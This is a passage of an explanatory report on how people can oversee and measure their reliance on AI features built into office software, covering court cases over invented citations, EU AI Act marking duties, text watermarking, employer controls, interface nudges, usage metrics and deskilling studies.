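Loewenstein and colleagues welcomed their result because it suggests that defaults can work without deceit. A vendor could be open about its AI features without losing most of its users. But the same result makes it harder to treat leaving a disclosed default on as a free choice. If people follow whichever answer is preselected, even after a warning, their answers partly reflect the decision of whoever set the default.

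These experiments also presented the choice to every participant, so they can't measure how disclosure affects people who have never opened a settings menu. A notice might matter a great deal to those people, simply because they would learn from it that they have a choice.

Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016) found that telling consumers about a default's purpose made it seem fairer but did little to weaken its influence. Getting them to spell out their own preferences did help, so it may work better than disclosure. An email program could do this without asking about every feature. The first time it had a summary ready, it could show the thread as usual and ask whether the user wanted summaries of long threads, with "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size. A user who ignored the question would keep seeing the full threads until she answered.

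## How can AI use be overseen when the user does not notice it?

Rules that tell people to declare or check their use of AI work only if they know they are using it. When they don't, oversight depends on the company that makes the feature, the organisation that pays for it, or the designers of the screen where the suggestion appears. All of them can reveal that AI is present, and some can show what it contributed. So far they do much less to show people how it influenced them.

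### Lawyers who say they didn't know

Courts keep the best public record of undeclared AI use, because a lawyer who files a brief containing invented cases usually has to explain how they got there. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such incidents. It held more than 410 when 404 Media reviewed lawyers' excuses for *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin later mentioned ten cases from ten courts on a single day.

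The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A few said they hadn't realised that a familiar tool contained generative AI, or that it could add anything of its own.

In *Nora v. M & A Transport, Inc* (2025), a lawyer before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana cited three cases, none of which supported her argument. She told the court she "now understands" that Westlaw Precision, part of the research service she always used, includes AI. The judge asked for her research history, and the citations weren't in it. A colleague, by then suspended from practice, had emailed them to her. Under oath, she said she had "assumed" they came from Westlaw and agreed that they hadn't. The court fined her $1,000, partly for misstating where the citations came from, required her to take an hour of training in generative AI, and referred her to a disciplinary committee.

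A lawyer filed a brief that cited nine cases and got something wrong about every one. He at first suspected that two AI-powered editing tools, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, had inserted the errors, according to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case*. But the final order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025) traces them to an AI legal research tool whose results he hadn't checked, and doesn't mention Grammarly. The judge made him pay the other side's costs for two filings. Six days later, National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025) still listed Grammarly among his tools but left out the research tool.

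An Oregon case is a more believable example of not knowing. A lawyer did his research on Westlaw, then used Microsoft Copilot for "fixing grammar, spelling, and improving badly phrased sentences", as he put it in a declaration printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025). The brief ended up with false citations. He knew AI was involved, but seems not to have expected an editing tool to add legal authorities. The judge imposed no formal sanctions after the law firm promised to educate its staff, according to a news report reposted as Briefly's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*.

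In Alabama, a defence lawyer knew that ChatGPT could invent cases but thought Ghostwriter Legal was a "reliable research program". According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, he was wrong and the judge fined him $5,000. His client asked for a new lawyer even though it would delay the trial. The lawyer apparently thought of invented cases as a problem with ChatGPT, so he did not expect them from a product with a different name.

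These excuses are weak evidence of how often lawyers are truly unaware, since every one came from someone hoping for a lighter penalty, and two of the four changed under questioning. Courts have largely stopped considering whether the lawyer knew. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that a lawyer is responsible for invented authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". The Louisiana judge likewise applied an objective test of whether the lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry, whatever she believed about her tools.

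A duty to check the result works even for a user who doesn't know AI was involved. It suits citations especially well, because a case either exists or doesn't, and an opponent has a strong incentive to look it up. It suits the office worker's report much less well, because no database records how sure she meant to sound about March. Once the proofreader has deleted "may have", she can check the sentence only against her own earlier draft.

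A duty to declare AI use is a weaker safeguard because it depends on users' honesty and on their memory, which is poor at separating the AI's ideas from their own. Ropes & Gray describes an Alabama bankruptcy case in which a lawyer denied that anyone had used generative AI on a filing, then admitted she had known otherwise. A judge who reads "no AI used" can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026) recounts a Sixth Circuit appeal in which the first clue to AI use was a brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI built into Westlaw, and few users will leave its name on a filing.

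Judges also learn less from declarations of AI use as AI spreads. Lawyers in Michigan told their court, in a filing that 404 Media quotes, that all the major research tools now include AI. If so, nearly every honest brief would include the same declaration.

### Marks for machines to read

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Because this duty falls on the provider, it applies whether or not the user knows they are using AI.

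The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the amendments gave generative systems already on sale until 2 December 2026 to comply, while systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date. Google released "Help me write" well before August, so it probably had until December to start marking the tool's drafts.

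The duty has an exception for built-in helpers. It doesn't apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The words "to the extent" tie the exception to what the tool is doing at the time, so the same product can be exempt for some uses but not others.

Grammar fixes are plainly exempt, but whether a rewritten paragraph is exempt depends on what the rewrite does. If the tool shortens three clumsy sentences and a careful reader would still learn the same facts with the same degree of confidence, the exception should cover it. This is difficult for the provider because its software has to separate such rewrites from ones that change the meaning, and do so millions of times a day. A cautious company might mark every rewrite, but then readers couldn't tell from the mark which ones changed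 the meaning.

The duty covers a reply that the tool drafts from an instruction such as "decline politely", because the worker has supplied no text to edit. If she instead types "can't do Tuesday, Thursday fine" and the tool returns five courteous sentences, the provider could argue that the tool kept her meaning and changed only the tone. That argument fails if the reply adds something she didn't say, such as an apology or a promise to send an agenda.

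The Commission changed its position on translations while writing its guidelines. The May 2026 draft required them to be marked, the law firm Covington reported, but the final text exempts them, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A tool can therefore translate an entire email without marking it. The marking duty does not cover source code either, but William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* warns that it probably does cover separate documentation written by the same tool.

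For the technical side, providers can follow a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote it in a process run by the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission published it alongside the guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). The Commission treats following the code as one way for a company to show that it complies.

Short office text is hard to mark reliably by any method. Information attached to a file is usually lost when someone copies the words into another program. A mark hidden in the choice of words survives copying but needs enough words to work on. In a well-known scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the generator secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step and favours the green ones. A detector that knows how the division works counts them. If half the vocabulary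 is green each time, unmarked text of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 green words, and the detector measures the surplus:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here *g* is the number of green words. If 70% of the words are green, a 200-word passage scores about 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-word reply with the same share scores only 1.8, and ordinary text would score at least that high about one time in 17. The edit that deletes "may have" adds no words, so it cannot carry this kind of mark at all.

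The worker would not see even a perfect mark unless her software displayed it. The Act requires visible labels on some published AI text about matters of public interest. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, that duty did not cover private messages or internal documents in the Commission's draft, and these made up nearly all of the worker's morning.

### What an employer can switch off, list or restrict

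An employer is better placed than a court or a regulator to know which AI features its staff have. If it has paid for a plan with a real off switch, its most direct control is to have an administrator turn a feature off in a given program, which works whether or not staff have noticed the feature. But the settings page shows only what the administrator has allowed, not who reads only the summaries or which sentences in a report came from an AI draft.

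A switch also affects only the program it belongs to. In the Louisiana case, the invented citations arrived in an email from a colleague, so turning off every AI feature in the recipient's software would have made no difference.

A useful inventory of AI features would list what each one does to the user's work, whether it acts without being asked, and where to turn it off. A worker who thought a formula had filled in her customer categories would learn otherwise from the entry "Fills the rest of a column by guessing from your examples, and can get single rows wrong", but might not from the label "AI-enhanced". Inventories go out of date quickly, though. One made when Gmail offered only stock replies would not mention the full drafts it writes now.

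An employer that bans AI needs such a list as much as one that allows it. 404 Media quotes a Texas lawyer who forbade his staff to use AI "without exception" after he discovered that his law clerk had written a filing with it. If the Michigan lawyers are right about research tools, his staff could break that rule by looking up a case.

Employers can also restrict AI according to how sensitive a document is, for example by blocking it in files labelled "confidential". This protects secrets, but a sensitivity label is based on the harm a leak would cause, and is a poor guide to the harm if an AI tool changes the document's meaning. An ordinary sales report would get the lowest label, and so the fewest limits on AI, even though a manager might use it to decide how much stock to order. A second label for documents that other people will act on, such as contracts, safety notices and staff appraisals,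 would address this better. It would still fail if someone chose the wrong label or pasted the text into an unlabelled email.

Written policies alone have a poor record, at least in the few cases that reach a judge. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, which Ropes & Gray summarises, a law firm had an AI committee, a firmwide policy and warnings from its general counsel, but two of its motions still included citations invented by ChatGPT. The judge reprimanded three of its lawyers and removed them from the case, but released the firm because of those efforts, so the policy protected the firm more than the client. In the Alabama bankruptcy case, the judge didn't sanction the firm either, but required it to certify that it was taking further steps, which at least demands action as well as a written policy. A policy is even less likely to work for a feature that starts by itself than for a chatbot that someone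 has to open.

### Making people stop and think

The remaining place to intervene is when a suggestion appears. Designers usually try to remove effort for the user at that point, but several experiments from 2026 added some.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran their study in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then gave each student eight suggestions, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, and a third drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The last would have added pages of background that obscured the hypothesis.

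The main comparison involved 129 students. Some simply accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

| | Accepted or rejected only | Also wrote a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Good suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Bad suggestions as a share of all those accepted | 45% | 32% |

The last row follows from the other two, since there were equal numbers of good and bad suggestions. Writing a reason made students more selective without putting them off good advice. But nearly a third of the suggestions they accepted were still bad. Many of the reasons were superficial, and some students didn't know the subject well enough to see what was wrong with the bad suggestions. Tao and colleagues can show that the requirement helped, but not whether it prompted real thought or only made accepting a suggestion more of a nuisance.

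The instructors hadn't told students to be suspicious of the AI, so the task was fair in that respect. But all the students could see eight separate suggestions from an obvious source. A third group received them as a batch with an "accept all" option, which is closer to how commercial assistants work. A configuration error stopped students who chose "accept some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the experiment doesn't provide a clean comparison with the usual design.

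Justifying each decision about AI output could take a lot of time. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who ask students to do this in 50 to 75 words per decision. For eight suggestions, that would be 400 to 600 words, more than most people would write in the email they wanted help with.

A shorter interruption might be enough. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, tested two kinds on 214 people doing writing tasks with AI, such as summarising a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer a short question about the plan's assumptions, a second had to say how the result would differ if one step changed, a third had to do both,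 and a fourth had no interruption.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. But participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably choose the one that reduces overreliance less.

The usual objection to this approach is that it annoys people, and there is decent evidence for that. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which the designs that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. Ghosh and colleagues' own result suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but they interrupted people only once per task. An office worker might see 40 suggestions in a day. Answering a 30-second question about each would take her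 20 minutes, probably more time than the suggestions save, and she would soon learn to click through the questions, as people did with consent pop-ups.

### Showing people where their goals came from

Interruptions can help people judge a suggestion, but they don't show how a piece of work developed. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a tool built to show this. It analyzes the record of a conversation with an AI to work out who supplied the aims.

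CoTrace breaks a task into an outcome, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, and specific requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. For each requirement, a language model looks back through the conversation for whatever led to it. It labels each earlier action as directly connected, implicitly connected or unconnected, and the labels determine a score. In simplified form:

a party's contribution to a requirement = the sum of the scores of that party's actions

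Suppose the office worker asks the AI for a reply to a supplier, and its draft mentions a deadline she hadn't thought of. She then types "make the deadline Friday". If her instruction scores 1 for a direct connection and the AI's draft scores 0.5 for an implicit one (values invented for illustration), the AI gets a third of the credit for the deadline (0.5 out of 1.5), although she typed the requirement herself.

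Kim and colleagues ran the tool on 638 real conversations. The models accounted for only 11% to 26% of the shaping of goals, depending on the type of task, but they contributed more of the detail. In writing tasks, they introduced about a third of the specific requirements. The researchers also manually examined a small sample of requirements that users had stated but the AI had influenced. The most common trigger, in 60% of the sample, was something the AI had just produced. People often find out what they want by looking at a draft, so whoever writes the draft has some influence on what they want.

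After ten people saw the analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that people had misjudged their own AI-assisted work. That is plausible and fits the memory experiments, but ten people is a very small sample, and the change is a correction only if the tool is right. Its accuracy was over 90% in manual checks. Participants also rated how well its analysis matched their own view, giving it more than four out of five on average, but these ratings may be weak evidence of accuracy because the analysis had just changed their views.

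The tool also works only on conversations, and grey-text suggestions and automatic summaries don't produce any. A vendor could log which suggestions appeared and which the user accepted. The log would have to include rejected suggestions, since they may also have an effect, but an employee might reasonably object to her employer holding a record of every phrase she considered.

### Presence, contribution and influence again

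The four routes make up for different gaps in what people know.

| Route | Presence | Contribution | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for users | Mostly assume it | Only what the author knows and admits | No |
| Marks from the provider | Yes, for anyone with a detector | Whole drafts better than small edits | No |
| Employer's controls | Yes, if staff see the inventory | Little | No |
| Changes to the interface | Yes | Yes, if changes stay visible | In part |

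The last column has "no" entries because neither a mark nor a setting records what someone would have written without the AI. In the Cornell experiments, telling people about the AI's slant didn't reliably protect them from it, so making users aware that AI is present isn't enough on its own.

Written justifications may not work against slanted suggestions as they do against errors. Tao and colleagues planted mistakes that a student with enough knowledge could find, but a slanted suggestion may contain no mistake. Someone who has to explain why she accepted a sentence in favour of standardised tests will probably write an argument for them, and putting the case in her own words could persuade her further.

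None of the four routes would reveal that the summary left out the finance department's objection. The worker already knew that AI had written the summary, a provider's mark would only confirm that, and her employer had approved the feature. If she were prompted to name the summary's assumptions, she could hardly answer "that nobody objected" without reading the thread. A list of the messages not used in the summary, placed below it, would help more, and she could read it in a few seconds.

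To apply the exception in Article 50 precisely, providers in the EU already have to work out which of their tools' edits change the meaning and which are only corrections. They could use the same distinction to help the writer, by fixing the typos silently, highlighting "may have" and asking whether to delete it. She would be interrupted once instead of three times, at the only edit that changed what she was telling her manager.

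## How can dependence on built-in AI be measured?

Measuring how much people depend on a built-in AI feature requires taking it away and seeing how much worse they do. Vendors and pollsters usually publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how many people have the feature or used it last month, but these can be high when dependence is low, or vice versa.

### One office, six answers

In an invented office of 1,000 people, the email program shows grey suggested text by default. In one month, 950 people see at least one suggestion, while the other 50 are on leave or write their emails elsewhere. Staff accept 80,000 of the 400,000 suggestions displayed, and 800 people accept at least one. The accepted suggestions contain 400,000 words, of which 300,000 remain after editing. Altogether, the staff send 6 million words.

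Measuring the last two quantities requires comparing work with and without the feature. Staff use a hedge such as "may" or "probably" in 24% of their emails with the feature, but would have used one in 30% if they had written alone. A morning's email takes them 50 minutes with the feature and 55 when the IT department switches it off.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People shown a suggestion ÷ everyone | 95% |
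| Use | People who accepted at least one ÷ everyone | 80% |
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown | 20% |
| Retained share | AI words in the sent text ÷ all words sent | 5% |
| Influence | Result with the AI − result without it | 6 points fewer emails with a hedge |
| Dependence | Performance lost on removal ÷ performance with the AI | 10% more time |

Neither the share of staff who use the AI nor the share of text it writes sets an upper limit on its influence. Here 80% of the staff use the AI and it writes only 5% of the words in their email, yet a fifth of the emails that would have contained a hedge no longer do.

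Averages also hide differences between people. Suppose half of the AI's words appear in emails from 80 people who write no more email than their colleagues. The AI then supplied about 31% of what those 80 people sent, and less than 3% of what their colleagues sent.

Not all six quantities apply to every feature. A thread summary has no acceptance rate or retained share, because the reader neither accepts it nor sends it to anyone. The office worker who read only the summary of the contract thread might not have sent any of it, but it determined what she believed about the contract.

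### What the published figures count

Most published figures measure use, and they differ in how well they capture AI inside other software.

| Source | What it measures | Does it capture built-in features? |
|---|---|---|
| Household surveys | Use, as people remember it | Only those that people recognise as AI |
| Employer surveys | Use by a firm | Only those that the person answering knows about |
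| Vendors' active-user counts | Use, with some exposure mixed in | Yes, but often not suggestions that users ignore |
| AI companies' usage reports | Use of the company's own models | Rarely |
| Word frequencies | Roughly the retained share, across many writers | Yes, but mixed with chatbot text |

In a US household survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 54.6% of adults under 65 said they used generative AI in August 2025. The researchers told respondents that generative AI creates content in response to prompts, and gave chatbots as examples. Someone who only accepts the grey text suggested as she types never writes a prompt, so she could truthfully answer that she doesn't use generative AI.

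The US Census Bureau's figure for the same month was 9.7%, but that is a share of firms. The bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. A manager answering for a whole firm may not know which AI features are turned on in its email program, or may not think of email as part of producing goods or services.

Vendors can measure use without relying on people's memory, but they choose what counts as use. Microsoft tells administrators how many users are "enabled", meaning they have a paid Copilot licence, and how many are "active", meaning they have tried at least one feature that they had to start themselves. Sending Copilot a prompt makes someone active, but just opening its panel doesn't. This rule excludes people who clicked the icon by accident, but it also tends to exclude the automatic output that people are least likely to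 notice.

Microsoft makes a few exceptions. Since 11 December 2025, it has counted people as active users if they view meeting documents that its Facilitator tool wrote in Loop, a shared workspace program. A licence holder can therefore be counted for opening notes that a colleague's AI generated. Microsoft's separate report on Copilot Chat excludes PowerPoint's edit mode, so a person can have AI change her slides without being counted as active.

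According to Google's *Review Gemini usage in your organization*, accepting a suggestion, such as an automatically filled column, counts as active use, but ignoring one doesn't. That would exclude people like those in the Cornell experiments whose views shifted even though they accepted no suggestions. Google also suggests that administrators look for staff with low adoption who might benefit from training, so it treats more use as better.

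A count of active users also means little without the period it covers, and Microsoft lets administrators choose 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. If everyone in an office had a 10% chance of using Copilot in any given week, 10% would be active over seven days, but 94% (1 − 0.9²⁶) would be active over 26 weeks. The gap would be smaller in a real office because people have steadier habits.

Companies give investors still broader figures. In October 2025 Microsoft reported 900 million monthly users of "AI features" across its products and 150 million monthly users of its Copilots. If the larger figure includes all the Copilot users, five in six of the 900 million used only other AI features. Some of them presumably didn't know they were using AI, but the totals can't show how many.

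By July 2026, Microsoft had sold over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). A seat is a licence that the customer pays for whether or not anyone uses it. In October, Microsoft reported that daily Copilot users had grown more than fivefold in a year but gave no new total (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives a figure of 950 million monthly users for the separate Gemini app, which excludes people who encounter Gemini only in Gmail.

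AI companies' reports on how people use their models have a similar gap. OpenAI and outside economists classified messages from consumer accounts for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). About two-thirds of the writing requests were to change text the user had supplied, much like the work of a built-in proofreader. But the study left out business accounts, and its data would not include anyone who used AI only inside Word or Gmail. Anthropic's reports on its Claude models also cover requests from other companies' software, which could include built-in features, but those records don't show which results the software's users kept.

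Word frequencies can reveal AI text without anyone reporting it. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves". The basic calculation is:

minimum share of AI-assisted texts = *p* − *q*

Here *p* is the share of texts that contain at least one of the marker words, and *q* is the share expected from earlier years. If 18% of an office's emails contain a marker word and the expected share is 12%, AI helped with at least 6% of the emails. Kobak and colleagues estimated that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. The estimate is a share of documents, so it could include an abstract in which AI changed one sentence.

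Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that, by late 2024, language models accounted for about 18% of the text of financial complaints by US consumers and up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases.

These methods can in principle detect the use of built-in features, but can't distinguish it from the use of chatbots. They also assume that people don't start using the marker words in their own writing. Grey text may be especially hard to detect this way, because the suggestion is usually the most predictable phrase. If an office had always written "looking forward to seeing you", its writing would look much the same after the software began typing the phrase.

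### Comparing a text with the AI's version

Researchers who have the AI's output can compare it directly with what a person wrote. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) does this for 41 documents and the chatbot replies that their writers had received. It looks for shared phrases, long copied passages and whole replies in a different order, and scores each document by its highest match with any single reply. Many of the writers had copied AI text in some form, and a few had used none. The score could understate the AI's share of a text assembled from several replies, because it depends on only one.

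Welzel and Vincent, who compared responses to a short story with an AI's suggestion, were more interested in people who don't copy. They used four measures: shared words, sentence structure, meaning and tone. The measure of shared words is the simplest:

overlap = different words in both texts ÷ different words in either text

If two texts each contain 60 different words and share ten of them, their overlap is 10 / 110, or 0.09. This is close to the average for people who hadn't seen the suggestion.

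Scores like these are hard to interpret without that baseline. On the measure of meaning, responses scored 0.676 when people had seen the suggestion and 0.642 when they hadn't. Only the difference of 0.034, which wasn't statistically significant, could be the AI's influence, so a score of 0.676 doesn't mean that the responses were two-thirds AI. Structural similarity did rise significantly, from 0.025 to 0.042.

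Most of the increase came from one of the two tasks. When people had to judge a character's decision and saw a complete answer, their overlap in words rose from 0.104 to 0.128. When they had to rewrite a scene and saw only an outline, the only significant change was in tone. A complete draft may well influence people more than an outline, but the tasks also differed, and the experiment can't show which of these explains the result.

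Even a reliable average is weak evidence about an individual. The average word overlap after seeing a suggestion was about half a standard deviation above the baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly three in ten people who never saw the suggestion would score at least as high as that average, so an employer couldn't use the score to decide whether a particular report contained AI ideas.

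Similarity also doesn't measure how much a change matters. "Sales may have dipped in March" and "Sales dipped in March" share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67, but only the second states the dip as a fact. A writer who deliberately avoids a suggestion's wording has still been influenced by it, even though her similarity score falls. A high score doesn't show whether she could have written the text without help.

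People may also change how they write in response to the score. Welzel and Vincent built an editor with bars that show how closely a draft matches AI text, and tried it with four students. One student tried to lower the bars, while another saw from them that there was room to rely on the AI more. Paraphrasing would lower the score but keep the AI's idea, so the measure would probably become less informative once people could see it.

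### Assigning the default at random

Comparing a feature's users with its non-users mixes up the feature's effects with other differences between the two groups. A company can avoid this by randomly choosing who gets the feature switched on by default, while leaving everyone free to change the setting.

Suppose 80% of staff use an AI drafting tool when it is on by default and 20% use it when it is off. People in the first group answer an average of 12.6 emails an hour, and people in the second answer 12.0. Then:

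effect per person moved into use = (12.6 − 12.0) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 email an hour

About 20% of each group would use the tool under either default, and another 20% wouldn't use it under either. The default changes nothing for them, so the difference of 0.6 emails an hour must come from the remaining 60%, which works out to an average of one extra email an hour per person in that group.

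Simply comparing users with non-users could give the opposite answer. Within the group that had the tool on by default, users might average 12.4 emails an hour and non-users 13.4, which still gives an overall average of 12.6. The tool would seem to slow people down by one email an hour because the fastest writers didn't use it.

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who gets which default.
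- The default changes how many people use the tool.
- Nobody does the opposite of whatever default they get.
- One person's default doesn't affect anyone else's output.
- The default affects output only by changing whether people use the tool.

A company can arrange the first condition and check the second. The third is plausible, since few people would turn a tool off only because it came switched on. The fourth is doubtful in an office, where people also receive AI drafts from their colleagues. Assigning whole teams at random would help if team members mostly write to each other.

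The last assumption fails if merely seeing suggestions changes people who never accept them. For example, suppose the tool shows suggestions in grey text, and "use" means accepting some of them. The 20% who never accept any still get through 0.5 more emails an hour, because the suggestions remind them what to say. This adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, to the group's average. Only the remaining 0.5 of the difference comes from the people whom the default moved into use, so the true effect on each of them is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.8, but the formula would still give 1.0.

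The original difference of 0.6 doesn't need this assumption. It is the average effect on everyone of making the tool the default, by whatever route. It may also be more useful to an employer choosing a default. The figure of 1.0 applies only to people who go along with the default, and might be quite wrong for enthusiasts or people who would always refuse.

To detect an effect of 0.6 emails an hour, the company would need 16 × (3 / 0.6)², or 400, people under each default, by a common rule of thumb, if individuals' output varies with a standard deviation of 3 emails an hour. It would need more people if it assigned defaults to whole teams instead of individuals.

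Comparing places where defaults already differ is a poor substitute for assigning defaults at random. Google leaves smart features off by default in Lyon and on in Chicago, but offices in the two cities also differ in language, working hours and much else. Allcott and colleagues came closer to random assignment in their search engine experiment by choosing at random whom to pay to change their default.

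### Taking the AI away

A withdrawal test compares how people perform with AI and after losing it. The result can combine two kinds of loss. In the invented office, a morning's email takes 50 minutes with the feature and 55 after its removal. Suppose similar people who have never had the feature take 53 minutes:

loss on removal = help lost + skill lost

(55 − 50) = (53 − 50) + (55 − 53), or 5 = 3 + 2

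If a company switched off its AI email feature for a week, it might find that staff took five minutes longer to write an email. It couldn't tell how much of that delay came from lost skill without also timing a group that had never had the feature. If that group took three minutes longer than staff did with the feature, those three minutes would show only that the feature was useful, as a spell-checker is. The other two would suggest that staff had become worse at writing email themselves, or were out of practice.

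Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured the second kind of loss. They gave online participants a series of fraction problems, with or without OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the AI each problem's solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

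However, Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with weak arithmetic could pass that test by using the AI, so the AI group may have kept more of them. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the researchers selected participants with a test everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI answered 76% of questions correctly, and the others 89%.

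Later scores in the second experiment varied with how people said they had used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, and those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%. People who never had it solved 77%. Not using the AI is unlikely to have made anyone better at fractions, so the groups probably differed in motivation or ability to begin with, although their scores on the easy first test were similar.

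The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards. The drop could reflect a brief loss of momentum or irritation at losing the AI, and nobody knows whether it would last until the next day. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, whereas pay for most office work depends on how well it is done.

Other experiments have found that using AI doesn't always make people worse at working without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI improved people's results in a game while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Players who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better in those later rounds than people who had never had it. Players who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it, so an employer who judged skill by AI-assisted work could easily pick the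 wrong people.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who didn't. The AI group scored 89% on the coding task and the others 69%, but in a quiz straight afterwards the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%. In a later test, 12 of the 29 AI users couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the other 26. The quiz measures memory of the work, which isn't quite the same as being able to do it again.

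*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an overview of such tests, describes a randomised experiment in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar code library. In another, unrestricted AI help with school maths improved students' performance during practice but lowered their later unaided scores. A version of the AI that guided students instead of giving answers largely avoided this harm.

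Evidence on writing is more limited. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays over three sessions, some with ChatGPT. Only 18 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The main results concern brain activity and memory, and the sample was too small to estimate how much worse anyone's writing became. None of these experiments removed a feature that people already had in their own email or documents.

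The best-known study of skill after routine AI use, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. At the old rate, they would have found growths in about 39 more of those patients.

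The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the two periods differed. The later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas, but other differences could have lowered it. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they found. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

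A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. That final rate was no real gain over the first period after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations.

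A modest decline in detection would fit both studies. In Norway, the plausible range for experienced doctors ran from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11% and 47%. The Polish doctors also moved between examinations with and without AI, which may encourage people to wait for the AI, while the Norwegian doctors lost it altogether. Office workers who have AI in one program but not another are more like the Polish doctors.

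The result of a withdrawal test also depends on how the test measures performance. Without thread summaries, the office worker would take longer to catch up on the supplier contract, which would show as dependence on a test of speed. But she would probably read the finance department's objection, so she might do better on a test of what she knew.

### Who has the data

Vendors can best calculate the first four quantities, because they control what appears on the screen and can record what users accept. Administrators get part of this information. For example, Google (2025) began giving them records of which Gemini features their staff use and in which programs. According to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, these records cover suggested replies, text completion and summaries that appear unprompted, and they extend back as far as 180 days.

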